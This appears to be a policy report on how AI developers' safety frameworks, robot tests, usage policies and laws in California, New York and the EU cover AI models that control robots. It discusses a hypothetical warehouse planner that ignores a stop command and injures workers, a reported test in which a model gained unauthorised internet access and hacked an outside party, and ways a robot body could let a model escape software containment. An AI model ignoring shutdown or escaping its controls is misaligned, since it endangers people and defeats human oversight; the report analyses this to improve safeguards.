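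| Framework | Closest threshold or definition | Evidence that it applies | What would follow | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Access to sensitive assets, and an ability to sabotage that raises the odds of a global catastrophe | An account of the risk in a Risk Report | Not covered in an ordinary warehouse |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Undermining Safeguards; Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | A tendency to defeat safeguards; an ability to survive, replicate and gain resources | A more robust safeguards case; a new Tracked Category | Discretionary |
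| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Loss of control | Failure to obey a shutdown, or conduct that would be assault | No deployment until mitigations reduce the risk to an acceptable level | Implied, but the tiers don't measure it |
| Google, 3.1 | Stealth and situational awareness | An ability to get around basic oversight | Periodic risk assessments and, if needed, limits on what the model can do | Implied |
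| Meta, 2 | Loss of control; physical autonomy | None specified for a failure to stop | Further research, or a new outcome in the framework | Discretionary |
| xAI, 30 June 2026 | Loss of control | Results from behavioural tests and simulated deployments | Mitigations, or a temporary shutdown of the system | Implied, without a threshold |

Most of these thresholds are defined by a model's capabilities, while the warehouse incident is mainly evidence of how the model tends to behave. A planner that openly ignored a supervisor might be quite bad at research, at hiding its intentions and at copying itself, so its developer could investigate the incident seriously and correctly conclude that the model had reached no threshold. Google's wording is more helpful because the developer has to act when it *cannot rule out* that the model will undermine human control, and that is much harder to rule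 out after the model has refused to stop.

The developers' incident procedures would probably apply sooner than their thresholds. Meta says it will promptly update its published report on a model if a major incident materially changes the risk assessment. Under OpenAI's incident response plan, staff investigate reports from users, regulators or the press and decide whether the law requires the company to notify anyone. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a far lower bar than the thousands of deaths in its Preparedness Framework. xAI may temporarily shut down a system completely if letting it run would materially and unjustifiably increase a risk.

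These powers also affect whether people have lost control. If the planner runs on the developer's servers, the developer can cut it off even if the supervisor's command had no effect. Under Meta's definition, people would then have regained control, although too late to protect the worker in the aisle. If every forklift ran its own copy of the weights, somebody would have to stop the machines one by one. Loss of control is therefore most plausible in robots that run their own models, but many of those models are small VLAs that the scope rules exclude.

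### Why actuators weaken the output-channel claim

OpenAI lists five claims that a Safeguards Report could use to argue that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm. Four are that the model cannot act autonomously, that its values are sound, that it reliably follows instructions, and that oversight will catch harmful actions in time. The fifth, System Architecture, is that the model cannot cause harm because it "lacks access to output channels" or the means to persist for long enough. OpenAI has to establish only one of the five for each known route to harm, so a report could rest on System Architecture alone.

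The claim works well for a model that produces only text. On an isolated computer, such a model can do harm only if a person acts on its output or a program executes it. OpenAI's examples of supporting safeguards are limits on internet access, tools, login credentials, files and the model's ability to keep information between sessions. Testers can check these limits with "canary evaluations", in which the model faces a weaker version of the controls. If it can't get past the weaker version, the full version is probably secure.

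A robot needs actuators to be useful, and an actuator is an output channel that remains when the network is disconnected. A robot arm on an isolated computer would be well contained by the standards of software security but could still crush somebody's hand. The part of the claim about persistence is also much weaker for robots. Regularly wiping the model's memory could interrupt a cyberattack, which may take hours, but a forklift needs only a second or two to hit someone.

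A robot body may also give a model access to channels that software restrictions have closed. A mobile robot with hands could press a key, plug in a cable or carry a memory stick across a room. It is speculative whether current models would do any of this to escape their restrictions, but a developer who claims that a model has no such channels has to account for the possibility.

Even for software, the claim holds only if the test environment is configured correctly. On 5 August 2026, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had gained unauthorised internet access and hacked an outside organisation during a cybersecurity test. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) attributes this to a misconfiguration by Irregular, Meta's evaluation partner, which left internet access unblocked. A working robot needs no such mistake to affect the outside world, because it is designed to do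 so.

This weakness matters for a laboratory, where a robot's small movements can produce something very dangerous, and for a large fleet controlled by one model. It hardly matters for a single ordinary robot, because OpenAI's framework only has to rule out severe harm, and one arm bolted to a factory floor is not going to kill thousands of people.

A narrower version of the claim would still hold for some robots. A developer could argue that the model's output channel is too limited for severe harm, rather than that the model has no output channel. A separate controller that the model cannot alter would cap the robot's force and speed and keep it inside a fixed area. This would be a physical version of OpenAI's "restricted permissions". But the evidence for it would be about motors, brakes and floor plans, and that information is usually held by the robot's maker, not OpenAI.

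Without the output-channel claim, OpenAI would have to rely more on the other four, and some of those are harder to establish for robots. A fleet that works a night shift alone is autonomous by design. Humans could approve the commands of a planner that issues one every few seconds, or at least the risky ones, but they couldn't approve each of the many movements a VLA outputs every second. Much would then depend on the model following instructions, which it fails to do in the warehouse case.

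OpenAI's canary evaluations could be adapted to test whether a model directing robots overrides safety limits or ignores stop commands. A developer could have the model direct forklifts in a simulated warehouse, give them a speed limit that is easy to switch off, and send stop commands shortly before a deadline. The developer could then count how often the model removes the limit or keeps the forklifts moving after being told to stop.

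## Checking what developers test on robots outside their frameworks

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both test models on robots, but they report almost all of this work outside their frameworks, in model cards (short documents published with models), technical reports and research posts. Someone who read only the frameworks would underestimate what the two companies know about their models' physical abilities. Usage policies also matter because they restrict what customers may do with a model even when no framework threshold applies.

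A robot test protects people only if somebody acts on a bad result, so it matters whether each test's result can stop a release, who makes that decision, and whether outsiders can check the work.

### How Google DeepMind divides up robot safety

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced three models on 30 July 2026. Gemini Robotics 2 is a VLA that can control a whole humanoid, whereas earlier versions moved only the upper body. Gemini Robotics ER 2 (short for "embodied reasoning") is a planner. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot's own computer. Any developer can use the planner through an API, but Google DeepMind offers the two VLAs only to selected partners.

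Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for the small VLA, recommends three layers of safeguards to prevent different kinds of accidents. In the first, an embodied reasoning model judges whether an instruction is safe in the circumstances, which the company calls semantic safety. In the second, low-level controllers plan movements that avoid collisions, keep the robot balanced and control its force. The third consists of safety mechanisms specific to the robot's hardware.

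No safety layer can replace another. A robot that gently hands a small child a cup of scalding coffee stays within every force limit, so only a model that understands the scene could prevent the accident. A model can correctly judge that "Put the plates away" is a harmless instruction, but the arm could still hit someone who leans over the table.

Google DeepMind tested On-Device 2 on particular robots and tracked how often they collided with things, how well they moved and how they coped with unfamiliar conditions. The card contains no collision figures. Testers also red-teamed the model, deliberately trying to make it fail. Most of the testing used standing robots with two arms, and Google DeepMind treats risks from mobile robots and whole-body control as outside the model's current scope.

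Red-teaming a VLA on a real robot can be dangerous, so researchers have also tested Gemini Robotics models inside a video model that generates realistic scenes. This lets them add a hazard and predict what the robot would do. They compared the predictions with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot and found that the method accurately ranked different versions of the VLA.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a page about the previous generation of models, compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. The company designed those models to stop work when a person enters the robot's operating area, but warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It makes customers responsible for using the models and their equipment safely.

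### What the ASIMOV benchmarks measure

Google DeepMind's main public tests of semantic safety are the ASIMOV benchmarks. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) presents the original benchmark, which was built from images of real scenes and hospital reports of human injuries. It contains about 500,000 situations and three million instructions.

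Each item in one part of the benchmark consists of an image, some context and an instruction. According to TensorFlow's *asimov_multimodal_auto_val* (2025), a catalogue entry for that part, the makers added undesirable elements to real images and then generated desirable or undesirable instructions. For example, an image might show a kitchen counter with a bottle of bleach added beside the soup, and the instruction might be to pour the bottle into the pan. The model judges the instruction, and testers compare its answer with the label.

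ASIMOV-2.0 added video. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) used generative models to turn injury reports into realistic images and clips in which a safe situation becomes unsafe. They tested whether models identified the risk, reasoned about it correctly and triggered an intervention. Google DeepMind's robot safety page shows a similar example. Given video of a child near an electrical outlet, a model identifies electric shock as the danger and puts the last chance to intervene at 3.5 seconds.

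Jindal and colleagues also tested whether models stay within a particular robot's limits, which the operator states in the model's instructions. One robot arm may safely lift a box that is too heavy for another, so common sense about boxes is not enough to tell whether a lift is safe.

The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests the planner as a supervisor of other software. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) says it measures whether the planner can enforce safety constraints, monitor its surroundings, judge whether a task is physically possible, and ask a person for clarification. Parada adds that the planner should refuse unsafe tool calls. This is close to the stop-command problem in the warehouse, but passing shows only that the planner recognises danger. It might still ignore a supervisor when it has a deadline.

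Google DeepMind leaves the ASIMOV-Agentic scores to a separate safety technical report, but its launch material includes a chart of two other safety benchmarks. Safety Instruction Following tests whether a model keeps to physical constraints while reasoning about a task, and Human Proximity tests whether it notices people nearby. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, gives the chart's figures in text.

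| Model | Safety Instruction Following | Human Proximity (1 metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |

ER 1.6 did worse on both tests than two general models not built for robots. Yet in April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (2026) described the model as "substantially improved" over its predecessors at keeping to physical safety constraints. Both statements can be true, since earlier models may have been worse still and the tests may have changed between April and July. But customers could learn very little from that description about how often the model would break a constraint.

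ER 2's scores are much better, but still too low for it to be the only protection. Its Human Proximity score was 93%, so a warehouse robot that met people a thousand times a day, in situations as hard as the test, would misjudge about 70 of those encounters. Some of the mistakes might be unnecessary stops, but others could endanger people, which is the reason for separate controllers and emergency stops.

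In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of research on robot arms and hands, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn that making one layer safer does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. A small misreading of the scene can go unnoticed for several steps and cause an accident only when the robot touches something. They also find little evidence about how safe VLAs are when they generate movements, and few safety benchmarks for tasks with many steps. ASIMOV mainly tests the planner's judgement, so a high score is little evidence that the system generates movements safely.

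The benchmarks also cover ordinary injuries, such as burns and electric shocks, rather than severe harm, so they would not show whether a model could coordinate a thousand robots in an attack. But a planner that reliably refused unsafe tool calls would make such an attack harder. If a company wrote a threshold for robots, the same research could supply a safeguard for it.

### Whether the model cards report a framework assessment

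Google's Frontier Safety Framework does not appear in the model cards for Gemini Robotics ER 2, On-Device 2 or ER 1.6. The cards contain no capability level, no framework evaluation results and no statement that the models are exempt.

The omission is surprising because Google DeepMind says it publishes the full results of its frontier evaluations in safety reports and summarises them in model cards. It did publish a full assessment of an earlier general model in the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*.

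Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the planner's card, instead says the model "performs similarly to Gemini 3.5 Flash" in complying with Gemini's safety policies, which are meant to prevent specific types of harmful content. It also mentions significant gains on semantic safety benchmarks and refers readers to the technical report for the newer tests.

Google DeepMind built ER 2 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and refers readers to that model's card for its architecture, limitations and acceptable uses. Google may consider any framework assessment of 3.5 Flash sufficient for ER 2. That would be reasonable for biology or hacking, since robot training is unlikely to make the model more capable in either area. But this argument does not appear in the card, and customers cannot tell whether Google assessed ER 2, relied on an earlier assessment or decided the framework did not cover the model.

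An assessment could include robots without any change to the framework's wording. Google writes that its risk assessments necessarily involve "cross-cutting capabilities" such as agency and tool use. A developer who connects ER 2 to a robot registers the VLA or the robot's navigation software as a tool. Evaluators who tested ER 2's tool use could therefore have included these tools, which it was built to use. One sentence in the card would be enough to tell readers whether they did.

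### Project Fetch and Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic has no robot product comparable to Google's, but it has published several robot experiments since 2025. In *Project Fetch* (2025), it randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. Each team had a day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with its own program, and finally without human control.

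The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in working out how to connect a laptop to the robot dog and read its sensors. The team without Claude rejected the easiest way to connect because of incorrect advice online, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball autonomously.

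The experiment also led to a small accident of a kind that frameworks do not cover. The Claude team told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, forgetting that the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot followed the instructions exactly, and an organiser grabbed it and switched it off before it hit anyone.

Project Fetch involved only eight people and lasted one day, so it cannot give a precise estimate of how much Claude helps. All the participants used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed the team without Claude more than it would slow people who had never relied on it.

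Project Fetch does have an indirect connection to a threshold. Anthropic explains that in one of its tests of Claude's ability to do AI research, the model must train a controller for a four-legged robot in simulation. The robot matters in that test only because training a controller is a machine learning problem, so a model could do well without the company learning anything about what it might do with a real machine.

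Anthropic concluded that if its models approached the threshold for automated AI research, it would need to monitor their skill with robots and other hardware, because that skill might improve abruptly. A year later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. By that reasoning, its response should now include robot tests, but the safeguards it has planned for the threshold do not include any.

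This ability improved quickly. In the follow-up experiment in *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 most of the same tasks without a human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot dog, typed the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed in 2025, Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the team without it had taken 361 minutes.

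Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It got the robot dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control. People who steered the robot by hand had fetched it after some practice, because they could see the ball drifting and correct the next push. Ilie and colleagues did not mention a capability threshold, but they noted that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics and that the gains came from general scaling. A developer can therefore build a model that is good with robots without meaning to, which is a strong reason to test for that ability.

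### Four levels of control in "Claude plays robotics"

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) describes the broadest of Anthropic's robot experiments. The researchers tested twelve models from five companies, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly in simulation. The simulations included the Unitree Go2 robot dog, the Unitree G1 humanoid, a Franka arm in a kitchen, and simple exercises such as balancing a pendulum. The researchers also tried some models on a real Go2.

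They varied how much of the work the model had to do itself.

| Level of control | What the model does | A result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Chooses each force or movement | The best model completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks |
| Programmatic | Writes a program that controls the robot | Several models balanced the robot dog for nearly two seconds |
| Reinforcement learning | Designs a training run and uses the controller it produces | GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview trained the most competent controllers for legged robots |
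| Pretrained controller | Gives commands such as "forward" to software that moves the legs | Claude Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 across eleven navigation tasks |

Models were poor at controlling joints directly. No model got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position, and the 5.5% success rate in the kitchen amounts to 11 successes in 200 attempts. The researchers also made the legged robots easier to control by pausing the simulation while the model decided what to do. Controlling those robots in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, and current models manage fewer than one.

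Pretrained controllers remove much of this difficulty, and companies already sell them for most commercial robot dogs. Small aids sometimes helped a lot too. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview a cursor that showed which object it was pointing at and how far away that object was, the model's success rate on ten kitchen tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Most extra camera views and depth maps made little difference.

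In another test, a VLA proposed the arm's movements and a language model supervised it, accepting, changing or replacing each proposal. Google DeepMind sells a similar arrangement of a planner and a VLA. On familiar tasks, the robot did worse under every language model than with the VLA alone, because the models kept overriding good proposals. On three new tasks that the VLA could not do by itself, the strongest models sometimes succeeded.

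Berman and colleagues conclude that tests of a model in isolation will understate what it can do as part of a robot system. This matters for the frameworks because they rely on software tests to establish what a model can do. A developer that tested only a model's direct control of a robot would find that it can hardly pick up a plate, even though the same model might be able to search a building when paired with a controller anyone can buy.

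In the trials on the real robot, no model completed even one lap of the office corridors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly placed a small bin safely to its left, walked straight into it and dragged it for a couple of metres. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and charged at the door until someone stopped the robot. These failures make large-scale attacks by robots under the control of today's general models less plausible, but such failures could still injure someone nearby.

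The study isn't tied to a threshold in Anthropic's policy either. The researchers measured ability and did not test whether models would refuse harmful orders or obey a command to stop. They call for better ways to limit a model's physical access so that it could affect only certain objects.

### A drone that finds and follows a person

The task in Anthropic's *Project Pilot* is the closest of these experiments to a dangerous use. Andon Labs, an outside company working with Anthropic, tested whether models could fly a small drone through an office, find a person from a photograph and follow them. This ability could be useful to search and rescue teams or to someone planning an assassination.

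Andon Labs split the job into five parts: building a map from video, working out the drone's position, navigating between rooms, detecting the person and following them. It tested 15 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on these parts in simulation and compared their results with those of programs its staff wrote with the help of coding agents.

Claude Fable 5 did best. It beat the baseline on every part except building the map in at least one of ten simulations, but on average it reached the baseline on only three of the five parts. On the real drone, it followed a person more closely than Andon Labs' own program did, but it could not move between rooms by itself and flew into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

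Splitting the task makes the result more useful as a warning. A test of the whole mission would have shown only a failure, then perhaps a sudden success once a later model could build maps. Testing the parts separately shows that this one ability is missing. Anthropic also reports that models can do a task consistently about six months after they can do it once, which gives a rough idea of how much advance warning there might be.

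The experiment used slow drones in one office with a few people, so it doesn't show that a model could find someone in a crowd. But it measures part of what a violent attacker would need, and Anthropic's policy has no threshold that the result would count toward.

### Where to look for OpenAI, Meta and xAI

Other groups have run robot experiments on some of these companies' models. Berman and colleagues tested two OpenAI models in simulation and Grok on the real robot dog. Andon Labs included eight OpenAI models in its drone tests, and Google DeepMind ran GPT-5.6 Sol through its safety benchmarks. Neither Berman and colleagues nor Andon Labs list any Meta models among those they tested.

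*LEASH* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by general models, reports that the release of GPT-6 Astra increased interest in connecting such models to robots, and that GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all support plug-and-play robot control. According to the paper, the safety of these robots has received much less attention than their abilities. The researchers built a benchmark, RoboRisk, and a safety layer that developers can add to most such robots, whichever model controls them.

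The best places to start looking for the companies' own evidence are the system card or evaluation report for the latest model and any paper about a robot project. The nine search terms used for the frameworks work there too. It helps to check whether a result concerns safety or only skill. In June 2025, for instance, Meta reported that its V-JEPA 2 model could control robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories and pick up and place new objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. The test measured how often the arms succeeded, not what happened to anything in their way when they failed.

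### What the usage policies forbid

A usage policy can forbid something that no threshold covers, such as ordering a robot to hurt one person. The general policies compared here date from 2024 and 2025. Companies change them often, so it's worth checking the current wording before relying on any of these rows.

| Developer and policy | Weapons | Vehicles and machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Usage Policy (September 2025) | Bans producing, designing or illegally acquiring weapons | Bans disrupting critical infrastructure; no general rule on operating machines |
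| OpenAI, Usage Policies (October 2025) | Bans developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional ones | Requires human review of high-stakes decisions in areas such as critical infrastructure and product safety components |
| Google, Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy (December 2024) and robot model cards (2026) | Bans helping violent extremism or illegal activities; no separate rule on weapons | For robot planners, bans safety-critical uses, including transportation |
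| Meta, Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy (April 2025) | Bans military uses and weapons development | Bans operating transport technologies or heavy machinery where this risks death or injury |
| xAI, Acceptable Use Policy (January 2025) | Bans developing weapons of mass destruction | No specific rule, but bans critically harming people |

Google has the most specific rule for robots. Google DeepMind's card for ER 2 forbids customers from using the model in healthcare, transportation or other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. A fleet of driverless forklifts fits that description well. A humanoid that tidies a home might fit it too, because it could easily fall on someone. Read strictly, the rule excludes some of the uses Google DeepMind advertises, and customers must decide which ones.

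Meta's rule is also broad, but it covers Llama 4, not the newer Muse Spark. Meta publishes Llama's weights, so a company could run the model inside a machine without Meta finding out. A developer that serves its model through an API can cut off a customer who breaks the rules if it notices, but requests to move forward and turn left would not reveal much about what the machine was carrying.

Rules on weapons also leave room for military robots. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition*, which cites Bloomberg, Anthropic entered a $100 million competition in early 2026 with a proposal to use Claude to coordinate drones. Claude would have turned a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions. The proposal excluded autonomous targeting and weapons decisions, and people could have monitored the system and shut it down. Anthropic did not win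 the contract. These limits were sensible, but they applied only to this bid, and limits for other customers would have to come from the usage policy or their own contracts.

### Which of these checks can stop a release

None of the robot tests has a published score that would prevent a company from releasing a model. Anthropic's simulated robot-training exercise comes closest, because it contributes to an assessment under the company's framework.

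| Check | Power over a release | Who decides | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmarks for Gemini Robotics ER 2 | No pass mark in the card | Google DeepMind, which does not name a decision-maker in the card | They can use the planner and download ASIMOV-Agentic |
| Collision tests and red-teaming of On-Device 2 | No maximum collision rate in the card | Google DeepMind, with its internal safety, security and responsibility teams involved in development | Only trusted testers can use the model |
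| Project Fetch | None for the experiment; the related training exercise informs Anthropic's assessment of AI research | Anthropic | They can buy a similar robot and repeat the tasks |
| "Claude plays robotics" | None stated | Anthropic | They will be able to repeat it once Anthropic releases the code, as it plans to |
| Project Pilot | None stated | Anthropic, for its own models | Andon Labs controls the benchmark and ran the tests itself |
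| Usage policies | None, since they govern use after release | Each company enforces its own | They can read the rules but rarely see how a company enforces them |

The drone benchmark is the most independent, because Anthropic has no access to it and so cannot train a model on it. Utomo describes ASIMOV-Agentic as a public dataset, and gmagazine, a site that reposts technology news, reports that its licence lets anyone reuse it. A university could therefore test ER 2 alongside Claude and GPT without asking Google's permission. But developers can also train on public questions, so a rising score might reflect familiarity with the test.

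Outsiders can check much less about the VLAs, which produce the movements. A robot maker that wants to know how often On-Device 2 hits things has to become a trusted tester or ask Google DeepMind for the figures. Even then, the answer would apply only to the robots Google DeepMind had tested, because the same VLA on a heavier arm could hit much harder.

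## Checking what laws and technical standards require for robots

The gaps in the frameworks would matter much less if other rules filled them. AI laws in California, New York and the European Union place duties on the developers of the most powerful models, while machinery law and technical standards apply mainly to the companies that build and install robots. Together, these rules address most of the injuries a robot is likely to cause, but they deal much less well with one model that runs many companies' robots.

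### How California and New York define catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to general models above the state's compute line. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, gives the definition that matters here. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

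- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act has the same definition but is not yet in force. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 people, so older summaries of the act may be outdated on both points. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also clarifies that a fall in a company's share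 price does not count as property damage.

The wording about murder and assault is the part that could cover a robot. Both laws also define an AI model as a system whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", so there is no reason to read them as limited to text. Neither definition mentions robots, so this coverage is implied.

Murder and assault depend on a person's state of mind, and the law does not recognise one in a model, so a court would have to ask what crime a person would have committed by moving the machine in the same way. In California, murder requires malice, which can include a conscious disregard for human life, and an accidental collision is not assault. A driver who misjudged a distance and ran over a colleague would probably have committed neither crime. The driver might have committed involuntary manslaughter, but that crime is not on the list.

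New York's criminal law defines assault more broadly. It includes injuring someone recklessly, or through criminal negligence with a dangerous instrument. The same forklift accident might therefore count as assault in New York but not in California, even though the two AI laws use identical words. Neither AI law's definition specifies which jurisdiction's criminal law to apply.

A developer could also argue that the risk is not yet material. In Anthropic's tests on a real robot dog, no model completed a lap of an office corridor, which makes it hard to foresee a model injuring more than 50 people in a single incident. That argument will weaken as models improve, and it is already weaker for a planner that sends commands to hundreds of heavy machines with their own reliable controllers.

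### One warehouse accident under SB 53

Suppose a fire alarm goes off at a large distribution centre, and 200 workers leave across a yard where driverless forklifts are operating. A supervisor sends the fleet a stop command. The fleet's planner, a frontier model, interprets the command correctly but keeps the forklifts moving to finish the day's orders. The forklifts seriously injure 60 people. The table changes one or two of these facts at a time.

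| What happens | Catastrophic under SB 53? | Must the developer report it to California? |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignores the stop command and 60 people are seriously injured | Yes, because it evaded its user's control; its conduct may also amount to assault | Yes |
| The same, but 50 people are injured | No, because the law requires more than 50 | Yes, as a loss of control that caused injury |
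| The same, but one person is injured | No | Yes, for the same reason |
| The same, but nobody is hurt and the forklifts start a fire that destroys $1.2 billion of goods | Yes | Yes |
| The model misreads the camera images and 60 people are injured | Probably not, because this is an accident and the model evaded nobody | Probably not |
| A manager orders the model to drive into the crowd, and watches as it injures 60 people | Probably not, because a person supervised the attack and the model obeyed | Probably not |
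| The model tells the forklifts to stop, but their brakes fail and 60 people are injured | No, because the model did not materially contribute | No |
| A small VLA below the compute line injures 60 people | No, because the law does not apply to the model | No |

The number of casualties determines whether harm is catastrophic, but a reportable "critical safety incident" includes any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. SB 53 does not define loss of control, but a planner that registers a stop command and continues anyway is a clear case. In California, the developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. In New York, it will have 72 hours from determining, or having good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. Both states allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

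Most of the frameworks' misuse thresholds miss the manager's attack, and SB 53 treats it oddly. The attack could count as catastrophic if the manager gave the order and then went home, because it would arguably have had no meaningful human supervision, but it probably would not count if the manager stayed to direct the machines. One could also argue that giving the order is itself human intervention, in which case neither version counts. The manager would be guilty of a serious crime either way, but SB 53 is about what the model's developer has to prepare for.

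The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a drone swarm that the Pentagon used lawfully would fall outside it, no matter how many people the swarm killed.

The text is also unclear about whether accidents in different places count as one incident. If a faulty update caused forklifts to injure one worker at each of 60 warehouses on the same night, the update might be the single incident, or each collision might be a separate one.

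Even where the definition clearly applies, the laws mostly require planning and disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and respond to it. Neither state prescribes the thresholds or sets a minimum level of safety. A developer could probably satisfy the law on robots by explaining why it considers the risk immaterial. But it must keep any promises in its framework. Under the New York State Senate text, large developers that break them face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

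Both laws should also help outsiders identify robot models. When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish the model's output modalities, intended uses and general restrictions. A VLA above the compute threshold would presumably have to list robot movements as an output. Large developers must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, which would help answer the question that the Gemini Robotics cards leave open.

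### Physical systems in the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

That chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), lists "capabilities to control physical systems" and access to physical systems, including critical infrastructure, among the possible sources of systemic risk. It also lists a lack of reliable performance and the number of people using systems that contain the model, which both apply to robots without naming them. A company that took all four seriously would have to consider the ordinary errors of an unreliable model controlling a very large fleet, which the frameworks'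 autonomy thresholds don't cover.

However, the code specifies only four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. To identify others, the signatory considers possible sources of risk, draws up a list of risks using examples that include "major accidents", and decides which are systemic.

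To be systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the companies that use the model. A planner used in hundreds of thousands of machines could meet the last two conditions. The first is harder to meet, because a small VLA that is not among the most advanced models could cause the same accidents. So a signatory has to consider physical control but can decide not to assess it as a separate risk.

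If a robot is relevant to one of the four specified risks, the code gives the developer less discretion to ignore it. Under the code, a model with different fine-tuning or tools is still a version of the same model, so a VLA that Google made from Gemini would count as a version of Gemini. Evaluations must also match how the developer expects people to use the model, including the tools it will have. A developer that planned to sell a robot interface should therefore test for loss of control with robot tools connected.

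Under the code, a developer can do less work for a model that is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the risk to occur, and must know of no difference in the model's "affordances" (what its setting allows it to do) that would materially increase that risk. A robot body adds many affordances, so a developer would need a good reason to use this exemption for a VLA.

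The code's reporting rules are the broadest of the AI laws discussed here. If a model's involvement leads to a death, even indirectly, the developer must report it within 10 days of learning that the model was involved. The limit is 15 days for serious injury or serious damage to property, and two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These rules apply whether or not the model is out of control. A signatory would have to report the accident with the misread camera images even if it injured only one worker. California's law probably doesn't cover that accident.

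This works only if the developer learns of the accident, and a robot maker may know about it without telling the company that supplied the planner. The code therefore asks signatories to check police and media reports and incident databases, and to give the companies that use their models a way to report incidents. Developers must also report any pattern of near misses they know of, which could reveal a dangerous robot planner before it kills someone.

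### The companies' compliance documents

Some developers put these legal duties in a separate document, so someone who reads only the better-known framework can reach the wrong conclusion about what is covered. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. The compliance framework covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page adds harmful manipulation. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no separate row for an attack in which a model hacks a factory's robots, but the compliance framework would cover it.

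OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as its California framework and as the public summary of its EU framework. This dual use probably explains why the framework's definition of loss of control mentions murder and assault, although its tiers measure neither.

Google uses a single document, while Anthropic and OpenAI split theirs. A member of GovAI's team, who had earlier argued that the split was unnecessary, tentatively welcomes Google's approach in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. A single text is easier to check. But none of Google's four risk domains is about autonomous violence, so Google would have to address the wording on murder and assault under misalignment, where its thresholds concern AI research and the ability to undermine human control.

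xAI also uses one document, and its wording has changed. The version from December 2025 covered catastrophic risk as California defines it, which brought in the wording about murder and assault by reference. In June 2026, xAI organised its risks around the EU code's four domains instead. The change shouldn't affect what xAI owes California, because the law applies whatever headings a company chooses.

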